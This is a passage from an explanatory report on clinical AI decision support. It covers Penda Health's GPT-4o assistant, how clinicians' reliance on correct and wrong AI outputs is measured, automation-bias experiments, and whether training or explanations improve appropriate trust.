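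### Coaching at Penda Health

The most detailed account here of what can happen after launch also comes from Penda. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes Penda's rollout of AI Consult, an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The assistant reads the clinician's notes during a visit and returns a green, yellow or red response. A red response opens a pop-up. The clinician must acknowledge it but can leave the decision unchanged. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

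Penda randomly gave the assistant to about half of its clinicians in 15 clinics and ran it in shadow mode for the rest. For the first month, clinicians had only initial training. Managers then noticed that clinicians who saw the alerts left almost as many problems uncorrected as those who didn't. They measured this by the *left-in-red* rate, the share of visits in which the assistant's last response in any category was red. The rate started at 35% to 40% in both groups.

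From March 2025, Penda coached its staff. Experienced users in each clinic explained the assistant's strengths and limits and gave weekly feedback. Managers showed each clinician their own left-in-red rate and how it ranked among their colleagues' rates, and praised those who did well. Coaches also got clinicians who wrote their notes late to write them during the visit, because their alerts had been arriving after the patient had gone to collect the medicine.

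The left-in-red rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the assistant and stayed at 40% among the others. Independent physicians, who did not know which group a visit came from, rated a sample of the records. The table shows how many fewer errors they found in the group with the assistant, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Type of error | First month | Coached period |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% (4.5% to 27.3%) | 31.8% (21.9% to 40.5%) |
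| Investigations | 13.8% (2.7% to 23.6%) | 10.3% (1.0% to 18.8%) |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% (−5.6% to 17.1%) | 16.0% (6.9% to 24.2%) |
| Treatment | 4.3% (−3.0% to 11.1%) | 12.7% (6.8% to 18.3%) |

Korom and colleagues take the improvement as evidence for coaching, but during the first month Penda's engineers also fixed slow responses and unreliable alerts and adjusted the prompts, and clinicians gained experience. The difference between the two periods is larger than chance would readily explain only for history-taking, and the benefit for investigations fell slightly. The coached period as a whole shows that the assistant and its support reduced rated errors, but not how much of the reduction was due to coaching.

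#### Discrimination or compliance?

Coaching can teach clinicians to tell good alerts from bad ones, or just to obey alerts. A drop in the left-in-red rate doesn't show which they learned, because the rate falls whenever a clinician clears a red alert, whether or not the alert was right. One Penda clinician complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down. Leaving that alert in red seems medically reasonable, but it would have counted against the clinician.

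Such cases may have been common. The physicians' ratings give the share of visits with an error for each final colour, in both groups together:

| Final response | History | Investigations | Diagnosis | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 33.3% | 29.4% | 46.2% | 68.1% |
| Yellow | 22.7% | 32.5% | 35.3% | 54.0% |
| Green | 14.5% | 30.7% | 20.5% | 33.6% |

More than half of the visits left in red for diagnosis had no rated error. For investigations, the colour was unrelated to the error rate, so a clinician coached to clear those alerts may have been ordering tests for no benefit. This evidence is limited because clinicians who could see the alerts may have acted on the correct ones, which would leave a higher share of mistaken ones in red, and because the physicians agreed only moderately well with each other about what counted as an error. Even so, zero is the wrong target for the left-in-red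 rate, and the most responsive tenth of clinicians had reached it by the end of the study.

Some evidence suggests that clinicians learned from using the assistant. Among those who had it, the share of visits in which any *first* response was red fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed between 45% and 50% in the other group. Clinicians with the assistant were avoiding problems before any alert appeared, perhaps because they had become better clinicians or because they had learned to write the fuller notes that get better responses from the assistant. Their notes did get longer, but the physicians' ratings suggest that more than the notes improved.

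Penda's coaching probably did a good deal to teach clinicians to follow the assistant, which helped because following it was better on average than ignoring it. Ignoring it also carried risks. An infant with low oxygen levels died after a visit early in the rollout in which red alerts had recommended oxygen, though it is unclear whether the clinician saw them. But following the assistant doesn't protect patients when it is wrong, and a green response doesn't guarantee correct treatment, since a third of visits that ended green for treatment had a treatment error.

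Penda could teach clinicians to tell correct alerts from incorrect ones with a small change to its measure. Each week, a senior clinician could review 20 red alerts, ten that clinicians left in red and ten that they cleared, and judge whether each alert was right. Coaches could then praise clinicians for correctly rejecting alerts as well as for making correct changes. Penda's teaching sessions used real cases in which a clinician had acted on a red alert and improved the patient's care. They should also include cases in which a clinician was right not to follow the alert.

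Coaching also takes time. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the assistant and 13.0 without it. If a manager asks staff to consider alerts carefully but doesn't allow for the extra minutes, staff will click through the alerts quickly instead.

### Refreshers and updates

Even with weekly summaries, nearly half of the pathologists Cai and colleagues surveyed did not mention the main rule. Some found the material hard to absorb before using the tool, and one thought it would have been worth rereading after a couple of weeks of use. A short second session about two weeks after launch, using the clinic's own cases, would let clinicians review the material once they have some experience with the tool. The main rule should also appear beside the output so that clinicians don't have to remember it.

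Updates can also make correct training wrong. Suppose a model makes ten errors in every 100 cases, all on poor-quality images, and its users have learned to check its output on those images and catch every error. A new version makes only six errors, but four of them are on clear images, where users have learned to accept the output. Four errors in every 100 cases now reach patients, up from zero, even though the new version makes fewer errors overall.

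Users may not know that anything has changed. DermaSensor sends software updates to its devices from a server as they become available. A hospital should ask the manufacturer for notice before an update takes effect, and match the retraining to the change:

- For a change to the screen layout, a message with a picture is enough.
- For a new threshold, users need the date, the new predictive value in counts, and the number of cases the tool will now miss.
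- For a new model, the hospital should run the old and new versions on the same stored cases and pick out those where they disagree. Users should practise on these cases and repeat the competence check before they rely on the new version.

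## How often clinicians follow wrong outputs and how reliance is measured

Penda's managers could see how often clinicians left an alert in red, but not how often the clinicians were right to do so. Research on clinical AI has a similar gap. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies, 57 of which measured trust. Of these, 41 asked clinicians to report their own trust, 17 observed their behaviour, and only six checked whether trust matched the tool's accuracy.

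### Why trust ratings are not enough

Questionnaires usually measure a clinician's overall opinion of a tool, but appropriate reliance depends on what the clinician does with each output. Someone who rates a tool 6 out of 7 may check every result or none. Clinicians' opinions can also differ from their behaviour. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022) cites research in which experts had a lower opinion of advice from AI, yet made about as many errors as non-experts when the advice was wrong.

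Clinicians' ratings of individual outputs are closer to behaviour, but they don't replace measuring it. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 radiology residents 15 invented breast-imaging reports, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk. Some estimates were deliberately wrong. Residents early in their training were less confident in the wrong estimates (median rating 3 out of 5) than in the correct ones (4 out of 5), but they still chose the right management in only 45.3% of cases with a wrong estimate, compared with 77.3% of cases with a correct one.

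A rise in trust can therefore be good or bad. Rosenbacke (2024), in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust*, concludes from a review of ten studies that trusting wrong advice and distrusting correct advice can both make clinicians less accurate.

### Two measures of behaviour

To measure reliance directly, researchers ask people for a judgement, show them the AI's advice, and then ask for a final decision. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on reliance, in medicine and other fields, and 20 of them worked this way. Ten used a pair of measures that Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023:

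$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{wrong first judgements that the person corrects after correct advice}}{\text{all wrong first judgements followed by correct advice}}$$

$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{right first judgements that the person keeps despite wrong advice}}{\text{all right first judgements followed by wrong advice}}$$

A person who always follows the tool scores 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second. A person who always ignores it gets the reverse.

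Suppose two groups of doctors judge the same 100 yes-or-no cases with an AI tool, and both rate their trust in it at 5 out of 7. The tool is right in 70 cases, and the doctors are also right in 70 before they see its advice.

| First judgement | Advice | Cases | Group A right at the end | Group B right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 18 | 8 |
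| Right | Wrong | 20 | 8 | 18 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| All | | 100 | 76 | 76 |

The groups do not differ in trust survey results or overall accuracy. But Group A gave up 12 correct judgements after wrong advice, while Group B kept 12 wrong judgements after correct advice. Relative AI reliance is 90% in Group A and 40% in Group B, and relative self-reliance is 40% in Group A and 90% in Group B.

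The two groups are equally good at telling correct advice from wrong advice. When the tool disagreed with them, Group A followed 90% of its correct advice and 60% of its wrong advice, while Group B followed 40% and 10%, so the gap was 30 points in both groups. They differ only in how readily they change their minds, and which habit is better depends on how often the tool is right when it disagrees with them. If it were right in 30 of the 40 disagreements instead of 20, Group A would get 31 right and Group B only 21. Training that just encourages doctors to trust the tool would make Group B behave like Group A without making anyone better at spotting errors.

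Ten of the 22 experiments used an older score that counts every wrong decision after wrong advice as overreliance. By that score, Group B's overreliance is 40% instead of 10%, because it includes the ten cases that the doctors had already judged wrongly on their own. The newer measures exclude cases where the first judgement and the advice agree, because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out, nobody can infer reliance from them. This removes 60 of the 100 cases, so each percentage is based on only 20 cases, and the 95% confidence interval around Group A's 90% runs from 68% to 99%. The newer measures also miss any harm from agreement, such as when a wrong output reassures a doctor who would otherwise have asked for a second opinion.

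Perfect scores on both measures would give 90 correct decisions, but that is an unfair target. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) proposes comparing people with the best possible result from combining the human's and the AI's information. A person who knew only the two yes-or-no answers in the example could get at most 70 right, because each side is right in half of the disagreements. Both groups reached 76, so the doctors must have used other information, such as how sure they were of their first judgement.

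Asking clinicians for a first judgement may change their behaviour, since people tend to defend an answer they have already given. In a clinic, a Viz HCM flag will often arrive before anyone has thought about HCM. Experiments that ask for a first judgement may therefore underestimate how often clinicians follow wrong outputs.

### How much accuracy falls when the output is wrong

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found the largest drops in accuracy. In the study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which made the system look reliable. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was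 wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

Diagnostic Imaging reports that the researchers had no comparison with radiologists reading without AI, so this drop includes both the harm from wrong suggestions and whatever help the correct ones gave. If the inexperienced radiologists would have scored 60% on their own (an invented figure), the wrong suggestions would account for 40 points of the 60-point drop.

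*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) did include a baseline without AI. The researchers recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states and showed them written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. For each patient, participants judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause. Each participant saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from an ordinary model, and three with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. One such model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Another linked excess weight to heart failure, according to Axios' *AI guardrails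 can fall short in health care* (2023).

Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. When predictions were shown without explanations, the ordinary model raised this by 2.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 5.2), and the biased model lowered it by 11.3 points (7.2 to 15.5), to 61.7%. Because the loss was about four times the gain, a tool that acted like the ordinary model for most patients and like the biased one for the rest would make clinicians less accurate overall if the second group exceeded about one patient in five. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that 66.7% of participants did not know that AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics.

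In a follow-up on treatment decisions, *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 clinicians similar cases and analysed the conditions for which the model's prediction was nearly always wrong. Clinicians made the right treatment decision 62% of the time without AI and 50% with it. With AI, they gave more unnecessary treatment (55% compared with 40%) and missed more necessary treatment (41% compared with 31%).

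Each of these decisions was a yes or no, so wrong advice could hardly have corrected a mistake. The fall from 62% to 50% therefore suggests that clinicians kept about four in five of the decisions they would have got right alone. This is only a rough estimate of relative self-reliance, because it compares averages, not each person's first and final judgements. It is still a better guide than the mammography figures to how often a wrong output changes a right decision.

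#### Outputs that are missing

The follow-up also tested the effect of withholding bad predictions. A second group of clinicians instead saw a message that the model was deferring to them. Their rate of unnecessary treatment was back to normal, at 41%, but they still missed 42% of necessary treatment, compared with 31% without AI. All of them had ticked a box to confirm that the model might still have predicted the condition when it deferred, but the researchers suggest that they took the message as a sign that the disease was absent.

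This complicates the earlier recommendation that sepsis software should withhold scores until the blood count is back. Withholding an unreliable score is probably still better than showing it, but a hospital that withholds it should check whether staff miss more cases while the score is unavailable.

A tool can mislead people in the same way when it fails to flag a problem. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study of ten British breast-screening readers. Their median sensitivity for cancers the AI missed was 71% when they read alone and 39% when they used the AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* adds that they looked at those cases less often and for less time. The study was small, but the finding matters for any tool that misses as many cases as Viz HCM does.

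#### Does experience protect clinicians?

In most of these experiments, experienced clinicians resisted wrong outputs better than less experienced ones, but how much better varied widely. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) tested nine readers on brain scans, some of which the AI had wrongly marked as showing an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery. The table gives the share of correct answers, counting "unremarkable" as correct for those scans.

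| Experiment | Comparison | Least experienced: comparison, then wrong output | Most experienced: comparison, then wrong output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Correct suggestion | 79.7%, 19.8% | 82.3%, 45.5% |
| Brain scans | No AI | 63.3%, 23.3% | 63.3%, 63.3% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | Correct estimate | 77.3%, 45.3% | 90.7%, 89.3% |

Wrong estimates barely affected residents near the end of their training, yet wrong suggestions badly misled very experienced radiologists. Differences between the cases may explain this surprising result. The residents read written reports that described the findings, and every wrong estimate was at least 33 percentage points away from the correct one. The radiologists had to interpret the images themselves. Experience probably helps more when the clinician has clear evidence against the output than when the image is ambiguous. The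 brain-scan result is also uncertain, since each percentage comes from only 30 readings.

### When clinicians reject correct outputs

Researchers less often study underreliance, which is rejecting correct outputs. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 measured overreliance and eight measured underreliance. Yet underreliance can do more damage, because most tools that read images are right far more often than they are wrong.

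The mammography experiment illustrates this. Even when the suggestion was correct, radiologists gave a different rating about one time in five. Suppose inexperienced radiologists behaved the same way with a tool that was wrong in only 5 of 100 cases. They would make about 19 errors after correct suggestions and four after wrong ones. Rejected advice would account for most of the errors unless the tool was wrong in more than about a fifth of cases. (Some of those errors may be harmless, because a rating one category too high or low does not always change the patient's care.)

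#### Ignored alerts

Strong and colleagues found reports of clinicians dismissing alerts and avoiding tools, and the Copenhagen dispatchers apparently did the same. Ignoring alerts is often understandable. Sánchez cites an outside test of the first Epic Sepsis Model, covering 38,455 hospital stays, in which only 12% of alerts were correct. A nurse who dismissed every alert would be right 88% of the time but would miss every patient the model had correctly identified.

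The share of alerts that staff override, like Penda's left-in-red rate, doesn't show whether staff were right to override them. The share of *correct* alerts that led to action is more useful, and the hospital can calculate it by reviewing the records of patients who turned out to have sepsis.

#### Rejected advice

In a randomised trial that Sánchez describes, 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, but the model scored 92% on its own. Physicians may have rejected correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, or asked the model poor questions and never seen the correct answer, but the trial didn't measure which. Language models have improved a lot since GPT-4, so the loss from either problem could now be larger.

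According to Medical Economics, an August 2026 essay in JAMA argues that AI alone may soon provide better care than physicians who use it, and that physicians' oversight could make care worse. Oversight would make care worse only if the AI were right in most disagreements and physicians were poor at recognising the exceptions. The GPT-4 trial is consistent with this, but its physicians worked from written cases and could not question or examine a patient.

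#### Trust that collapses after an error

Strong and colleagues also describe studies in which clinicians' trust fell sharply after they saw a tool make a mistake, even though the tool was still performing within the expected range. Psychologists call the general reluctance to use algorithms *algorithm aversion*. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (2026) summarises mixed evidence on it. In some studies, people preferred human decisions even after seeing evidence that an algorithm's decisions were better. In others, non-experts preferred the algorithm but experts did not.

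This reaction is especially likely with Viz HCM. At a prevalence of 0.2%, the first flag a doctor sees has an 86% chance of being false, and the first three have a 64% chance of all being false. A doctor who gave up on the tool after one visible mistake would usually do so at the first flag, even though the tool was performing as the FDA's figures predict. Users should compare the number of false flags they see with the number they were told to expect.

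### Do the experiments resemble practice?

Errors were far more common in these experiments than they should be in a clinic. The AI suggestions were wrong in 30% of the test cases in the mammography study. In both studies by Jabbour and colleagues, half of the AI-assisted cases used predictions that came from the biased model or that researchers had selected as harmful. Disease can also be far more common in test sets than in practice. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, used equal numbers of mammograms with and without cancer. In the Swedish screening trial that Sánchez reviews, radiologists using AI found cancer in about six women per 1,000.

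These conditions could bias the results in either direction. Participants who see many errors may become more suspicious of the tool than they would be at work, where it might be right 50 times in a row before it fails. But participants may also follow the tool more readily than they would at work, because a careless answer in an online survey harms nobody and they can't examine the patient or ask a colleague.

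Seven of the 22 experiments used simulated tools, which let researchers invent errors and can allow them to put those errors in easy cases, where they are simpler to catch. A real tool tends to fail on hard cases, where the clinician is also unsure and may be more willing to follow it. Twenty of the 22 experiments tested mostly members of the public, so their results are weak evidence about specialists.

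Researchers use so many errors because they would need 800 cases to collect 40 real mistakes from a tool that is wrong in 5% of cases. They can keep the high error rate if they report the results for correct and wrong outputs separately, so that a hospital can apply its own tool's error rate to them, as in the mammography calculation above. People may still behave differently when errors are rare, and researchers would have to observe clinicians at work to find out.

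### Is reliance the wrong target?

Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, argue that measures of trust, reliance, acceptance and performance on the AI's own task often miss what makes a tool useful. They make four objections:

- Clinicians may adopt part of a recommendation, but experiments often make them accept or reject all of it.
- The tool's role in an experiment may be unrealistic. In practice, its advice might appear only after the doctor has placed the order.
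- The AI's task may be only one part of the clinician's. A wrong diagnosis could still prompt a useful test or an earlier follow-up appointment.
- A tool may help in ways nobody planned, for instance by helping a doctor explain a decision to a patient.

A later experiment supports the first objection. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, gave 228 American critical care physicians up to six complex sepsis cases. For each case, the physicians chose among 14 to 16 combinations of fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. Five specialists had already rated these combinations. Physicians who saw a single recommended treatment chose one of the top-rated options in 56.3% of decisions, compared with 47.1% for physicians without advice. If they had always followed the recommendation, they would have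 chosen a top-rated option in only 31.8% of decisions.

Physicians who saw the advice chose exactly the recommended treatment more often than unaided physicians did (26.8% compared with 8.0%). The increase was not clearly larger when the advice was good, which suggests some overreliance. When the advice was poor, they also seemed to move towards neighbouring options, for example by accepting the fluids but changing the drugs (38.8% chose a neighbouring option, compared with 25.5% without advice). A measure that records only "followed" or "not followed" would count these neighbouring choices as rejections.

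The study's claim that physicians turned weak advice into better plans needs more support. The shift towards neighbouring options after poor advice could be due to chance (p = 0.09), and so could the advantage over unaided physicians (p = 0.077). A result above 31.8% shows only that physicians did not follow the recommendation blindly. Advice did not help in every form, since physicians who saw a list of treatments to avoid chose a top-rated option in only 42.9% of decisions.

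The 2025 paper accepts that measures of reliance can be meaningful in simple situations and asks researchers to test tools within the clinician's wider work. That position is reasonable, and it leaves a large role for these measures in evaluating tools like Viz HCM and DermaSensor, whose main output is a single flag or category. The doctor usually orders a scan, makes a referral, or does neither, so partial acceptance is less of a problem than in sepsis treatment.

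The third objection does require a change in how researchers score flags. The usual scoring counts a doctor who investigates a false Viz HCM flag as having followed a wrong output, even though investigating was reasonable. Researchers should therefore compare the doctor's action with what specialists would have done if they had the same information and did not know the final diagnosis.

Patient outcomes matter more than reliance, but measuring them can't replace measuring reliance. In Copenhagen, an accurate model produced no clear benefit, and the hospital service could not have known from that result alone whether to improve the model or the way dispatchers used it.

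## Whether training produces appropriate trust

The goal of training is for clinicians to get better at telling which of a tool's outputs to follow. Training may instead lead them to follow outputs more often, or less often, regardless of whether the outputs are right. When a decision is a yes or no, a clinician is right after following a correct output or rejecting a wrong one.

| | Correct outputs followed | Wrong outputs followed | Accuracy if half of outputs are wrong | Accuracy if one in ten is wrong |
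|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80% | 50% | 65% | 77% |
| More trust in everything | 90% | 60% | 65% | 85% |
| Less trust in everything | 60% | 30% | 65% | 61% |
| Better discrimination | 90% | 40% | 75% | 87% |

If half of a tool's outputs are wrong, clinicians' accuracy rises only when they get better at telling correct outputs from wrong ones. When errors are rarer, clinicians can gain nearly as much accuracy by trusting every output more. But they then catch fewer wrong outputs than before, and catching those is the main reason to have a clinician check the tool.

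*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on ways to display AI advice, shows how easily greater reliance on AI can look like more appropriate trust. Its main score was the share of decisions in which people followed correct advice or overrode wrong advice, which rose from 61.8% with plain advice to 66.9% with the most detailed display. The AI was right in 75% of trials, so following all advice, right or wrong, 10 percentage points more often would raise the score by 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 10 = 5 points, about the increase observed. The researchers analysed correct and wrong advice separately and concluded that people had become more willing to follow the AI but no better at recognising its errors.

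### Trained physicians given wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports the most relevant trial of clinicians with AI training. It took place in Pakistan and included 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside the usual resources. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, could see the unmodified recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had deliberately inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

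Reviewers who did not know which group each physician was in scored the physicians' reasoning. The average score was 84.9% for physicians who received error-free recommendations and 73.3% for those who received the partly wrong ones, an adjusted difference of 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

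These averages cover all six cases, so they understate the effect of a wrong recommendation. If the second group also got 90.5% of the three unaltered cases right, it must have got about 62% of the altered ones right, a drop of 29 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. If wrong recommendations did not affect the other 30%, the drop among those who consulted it was about 40 points.

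The trial shows that physicians with 20 hours of training can still be misled by wrong advice. Every participant had received the training, so the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse. As in the mammography experiment, the comparison group had correct advice, so part of the drop in performance comes from losing that help rather than from being misled. To measure the effect of training, researchers would need to randomise physicians to training or no training, then give some physicians in each group correct recommendations and the others partly wrong ones.

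Other studies of AI education have the same gap or a worse one. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, medical students heard a lecture on AI's capabilities and limits, then ranked possible diagnoses for a case before and after using a chatbot. The 185 students in the sample were more accurate after using the chatbot. But the lecture came before both rankings, so the improvement is evidence about the effect of the chatbot, not the lecture.

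*Artificial Intelligence Legal Literacy and Procedure-Concordant Use of an AI-Enabled Early-Warning System* studied nurses who use an AI system in a Romanian hospital. Nurses who knew more about AI law and oversight followed the hospital's procedure for the system more often. So did nurses with earlier training in AI governance, but that link weakened after the researchers adjusted for knowledge. Training presumably works by adding knowledge, and the adjustment removes that part of its effect, so the weaker link is not in itself evidence against training. A bigger problem is that the link was no longer statistically significant after the researchers weighted the data. In any case, a nurse can follow the procedure perfectly and still believe a wrong alert.

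*When Do Physicians Trust AI?*, a study based on written cases, found that physicians with previous exposure to AI were more confident in their decisions, and concludes that this shows the importance of AI training. The finding doesn't support that conclusion, because physicians who trusted every output would also be more confident. Giving physicians additional information did not significantly change their confidence, which is weak evidence against relying on longer labels in place of training.

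### Medical training is not AI training

One study reports an interaction between "training completion" and whether the tool was correct, which sounds like evidence for AI training. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, however, the phrase refers to *medical* training, and none of the participants had any formal education in AI. The 21 participants, about half of them still in medical training, each read the records of four real children and decided whether to refer them for an autism evaluation. For two of the four, software underlined behaviours relevant to autism and suggested a diagnosis. The table gives the number of correct decisions:

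| | Tool correct | Tool wrong | No tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still in medical training | 11 of 16 (69%) | 0 of 4 | 13 of 20 (65%) |
| Medical training complete | 9 of 16 (56%) | 4 of 6 (67%) | 15 of 22 (68%) |

The interaction was statistically significant (p = 0.031), but it depends on ten decisions about two children. If the tool's errors had misled both groups equally, a split as uneven as 0 of 4 and 4 of 6 would still occur about 8% of the time. The result for trainees is more believable because of one child's record, in which the researchers had mistakenly left a sentence stating that the child had autism. Three of the four trainees who read this record without the tool decided correctly, but both who saw the tool's contrary suggestion got it wrong.

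In the study, experienced clinicians were right slightly less often when the tool's suggestion was correct than when they had no tool. The study credits them with productive scepticism, but the evidence for that is thin, and the result looks more like underreliance. The study also recommends AI-literacy training, which may be sensible, but did not test it.

### Practice with failures

Some of the best evidence on training comes from engineering students who supervised the life-support system of a simulated spacecraft. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke and diagnosed the fault. Like a clinical tool, the aid could fail to raise an alarm or could give a wrong diagnosis.

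Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, first taught 24 students to find faults by hand. They then warned them all that the diagnostic aid might fail and told them to cross-check it. For half the students, the aid also missed two of the ten faults during practice, and the experimenter gave them feedback on what they had overlooked.

In the test, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed one. Of the students who had practised with misses, 18% overlooked that fault, compared with 80% of those who had only heard the warning. When the aid missed another fault a little later, 18% and 22% overlooked it. The second group had apparently learned about as much from one real failure as the first had from practice.

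At the end of the test, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students followed it, with no difference between the groups. Practice with misses had made students watch the system while the aid was silent, but had not made them check its diagnoses. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which students who met false diagnoses in practice checked diagnoses more thoroughly but watched no more closely while the aid was silent. A clinician who practises only on false flags may therefore learn nothing about missed cases, so onboarding needs to include practice with both kinds of error.

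*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) used the same simulation with 88 students, who were also told to cross-check every diagnosis. For half of the students, the aid's first diagnosis in the session was wrong. The aid then gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before a final wrong one. The table shows how many students followed the final wrong diagnosis.

| Correct diagnoses before the final error | No earlier failure | Earlier failure |
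|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Both | 9 of 44 (20%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |

Together, these figures support practice with failures, but nearly all of the difference comes from students who had seen only five correct diagnoses since the failure. After 20 correct diagnoses, the two groups were almost the same. The numbers are too small to prove that the protection wore off, and students who had seen an early failure checked more of the relevant data throughout the two-hour session (97% compared with 92%). Still, a clinician could easily see hundreds of correct outputs between two errors.

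The extra checking is encouraging because, unlike general distrust, it gives users a reason to accept or reject each diagnosis. These students' trust in the aid fell sharply after the early failure and never fully recovered, but they took no longer over each diagnosis than the others did.

Checking does not always catch errors, though. Five of the 11 students who followed the final error had opened all the data they needed to detect it, and four of the five seem to have looked at the data without taking it in. A doctor can likewise open an echocardiogram without really reading it. Training should therefore ask for something more specific than "check the output", such as writing down the wall thickness and blood pressure before accepting an HCM flag.

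The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The experiments support this if "prevented" means eliminated, since two students with earlier experience of failure still followed the wrong diagnosis. But Reichenbach and colleagues' results are evidence against the conclusion if it means that training has no effect.

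It is less clear how much of this applies to medicine. The students had to pass a test of finding faults by hand before they could take part, and they could see the data needed to verify each diagnosis with one click. A radiologist looking at an ambiguous mammogram may have nothing so decisive to check. Research on the public has a different limitation. Chiang and Yin (2022), in *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance*, studied people without expertise in the technology, and the drills on traffic lights described earlier also used crowd workers. Such people may gain more than clinicians from a lesson about where a model fails, because they have fewer habits to change, or they may gain less, because they have less knowledge of the subject to rely on when they reject an output.

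### Explanations

Instead of changing the clinician, developers can change what the tool displays. Most of the research on this concerns explanations of individual outputs.

In a trial by Jabbour and colleagues that used deliberately biased models, some clinicians also saw heat maps marking the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced each prediction. The biased predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without heat maps and by 9.1 points with them. The difference of 2.3 points (rounded) could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). Predictions from models without this bias raised accuracy by 2.9 points without heat maps and by 4.4 points with them.

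The heat maps might have failed partly because they show which parts of an image influenced a model's output, but not how. If a model rates pneumonia as likely in everyone aged 80 or over, a heat map cannot show that age is the reason, because no region of an X-ray is labelled with it. Even if the map highlights something odd, the clinician has to recognise it as a sign of bias, and two-thirds of the participants did not know that such bias was possible. The clinicians were also judging the whole case, which AuntMinnie reports included symptoms and examination findings. These could make a wrong diagnosis seem plausible whatever the map showed. A short lesson on bias might have made the maps more useful, but the trial did not test that combination.

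In the wider literature, explanations have mixed effects. Strong and colleagues found 53 studies that prominently featured explanations or displays of uncertainty. In 38 of them, these features made the AI easier to interpret and improved diagnosis. But 22 (some of them the same studies) found that some formats added mental work or made users rely on the AI too much.

Some apparent benefits of explanations come from the prediction itself. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Working alone, they were right 82.5% of the time. This rose to 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when a heat map was added. The gain from the heat map was not statistically significant. It is also hard to interpret because the surgeons went through the three conditions in the same order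 and may have improved with practice.

Explanations can also raise confidence without raising accuracy. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that participating hospitals already use for kidney patients and pregnant women. It charts a patient's risk over time, lists the factors behind it and adds a written recommendation. The 16 clinicians felt more confident with it, but their diagnoses were about as accurate as before. Senior clinicians explored the data more actively and used it to challenge the system, while junior ones tended to use the system to organise their analysis. This suggests that the same display can lead some users to check the system and others to accept its output.

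Language models allow a more detailed kind of support called atomic fact-checking, which splits an answer into single claims and compares each with a trusted source. In a 2026 oncology trial, this raised clinicians' trust in the model's recommendations. Judging whether this trust is appropriate requires a separate trust rating for wrong recommendations, because every claim in a recommendation can match the guidelines while the recommendation is wrong for the patient. This can happen, for example, if nobody told the model about the patient's kidney failure. Seeing that each claim was verified could make clinicians more likely to believe the wrong recommendation.

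### Forming a judgement first

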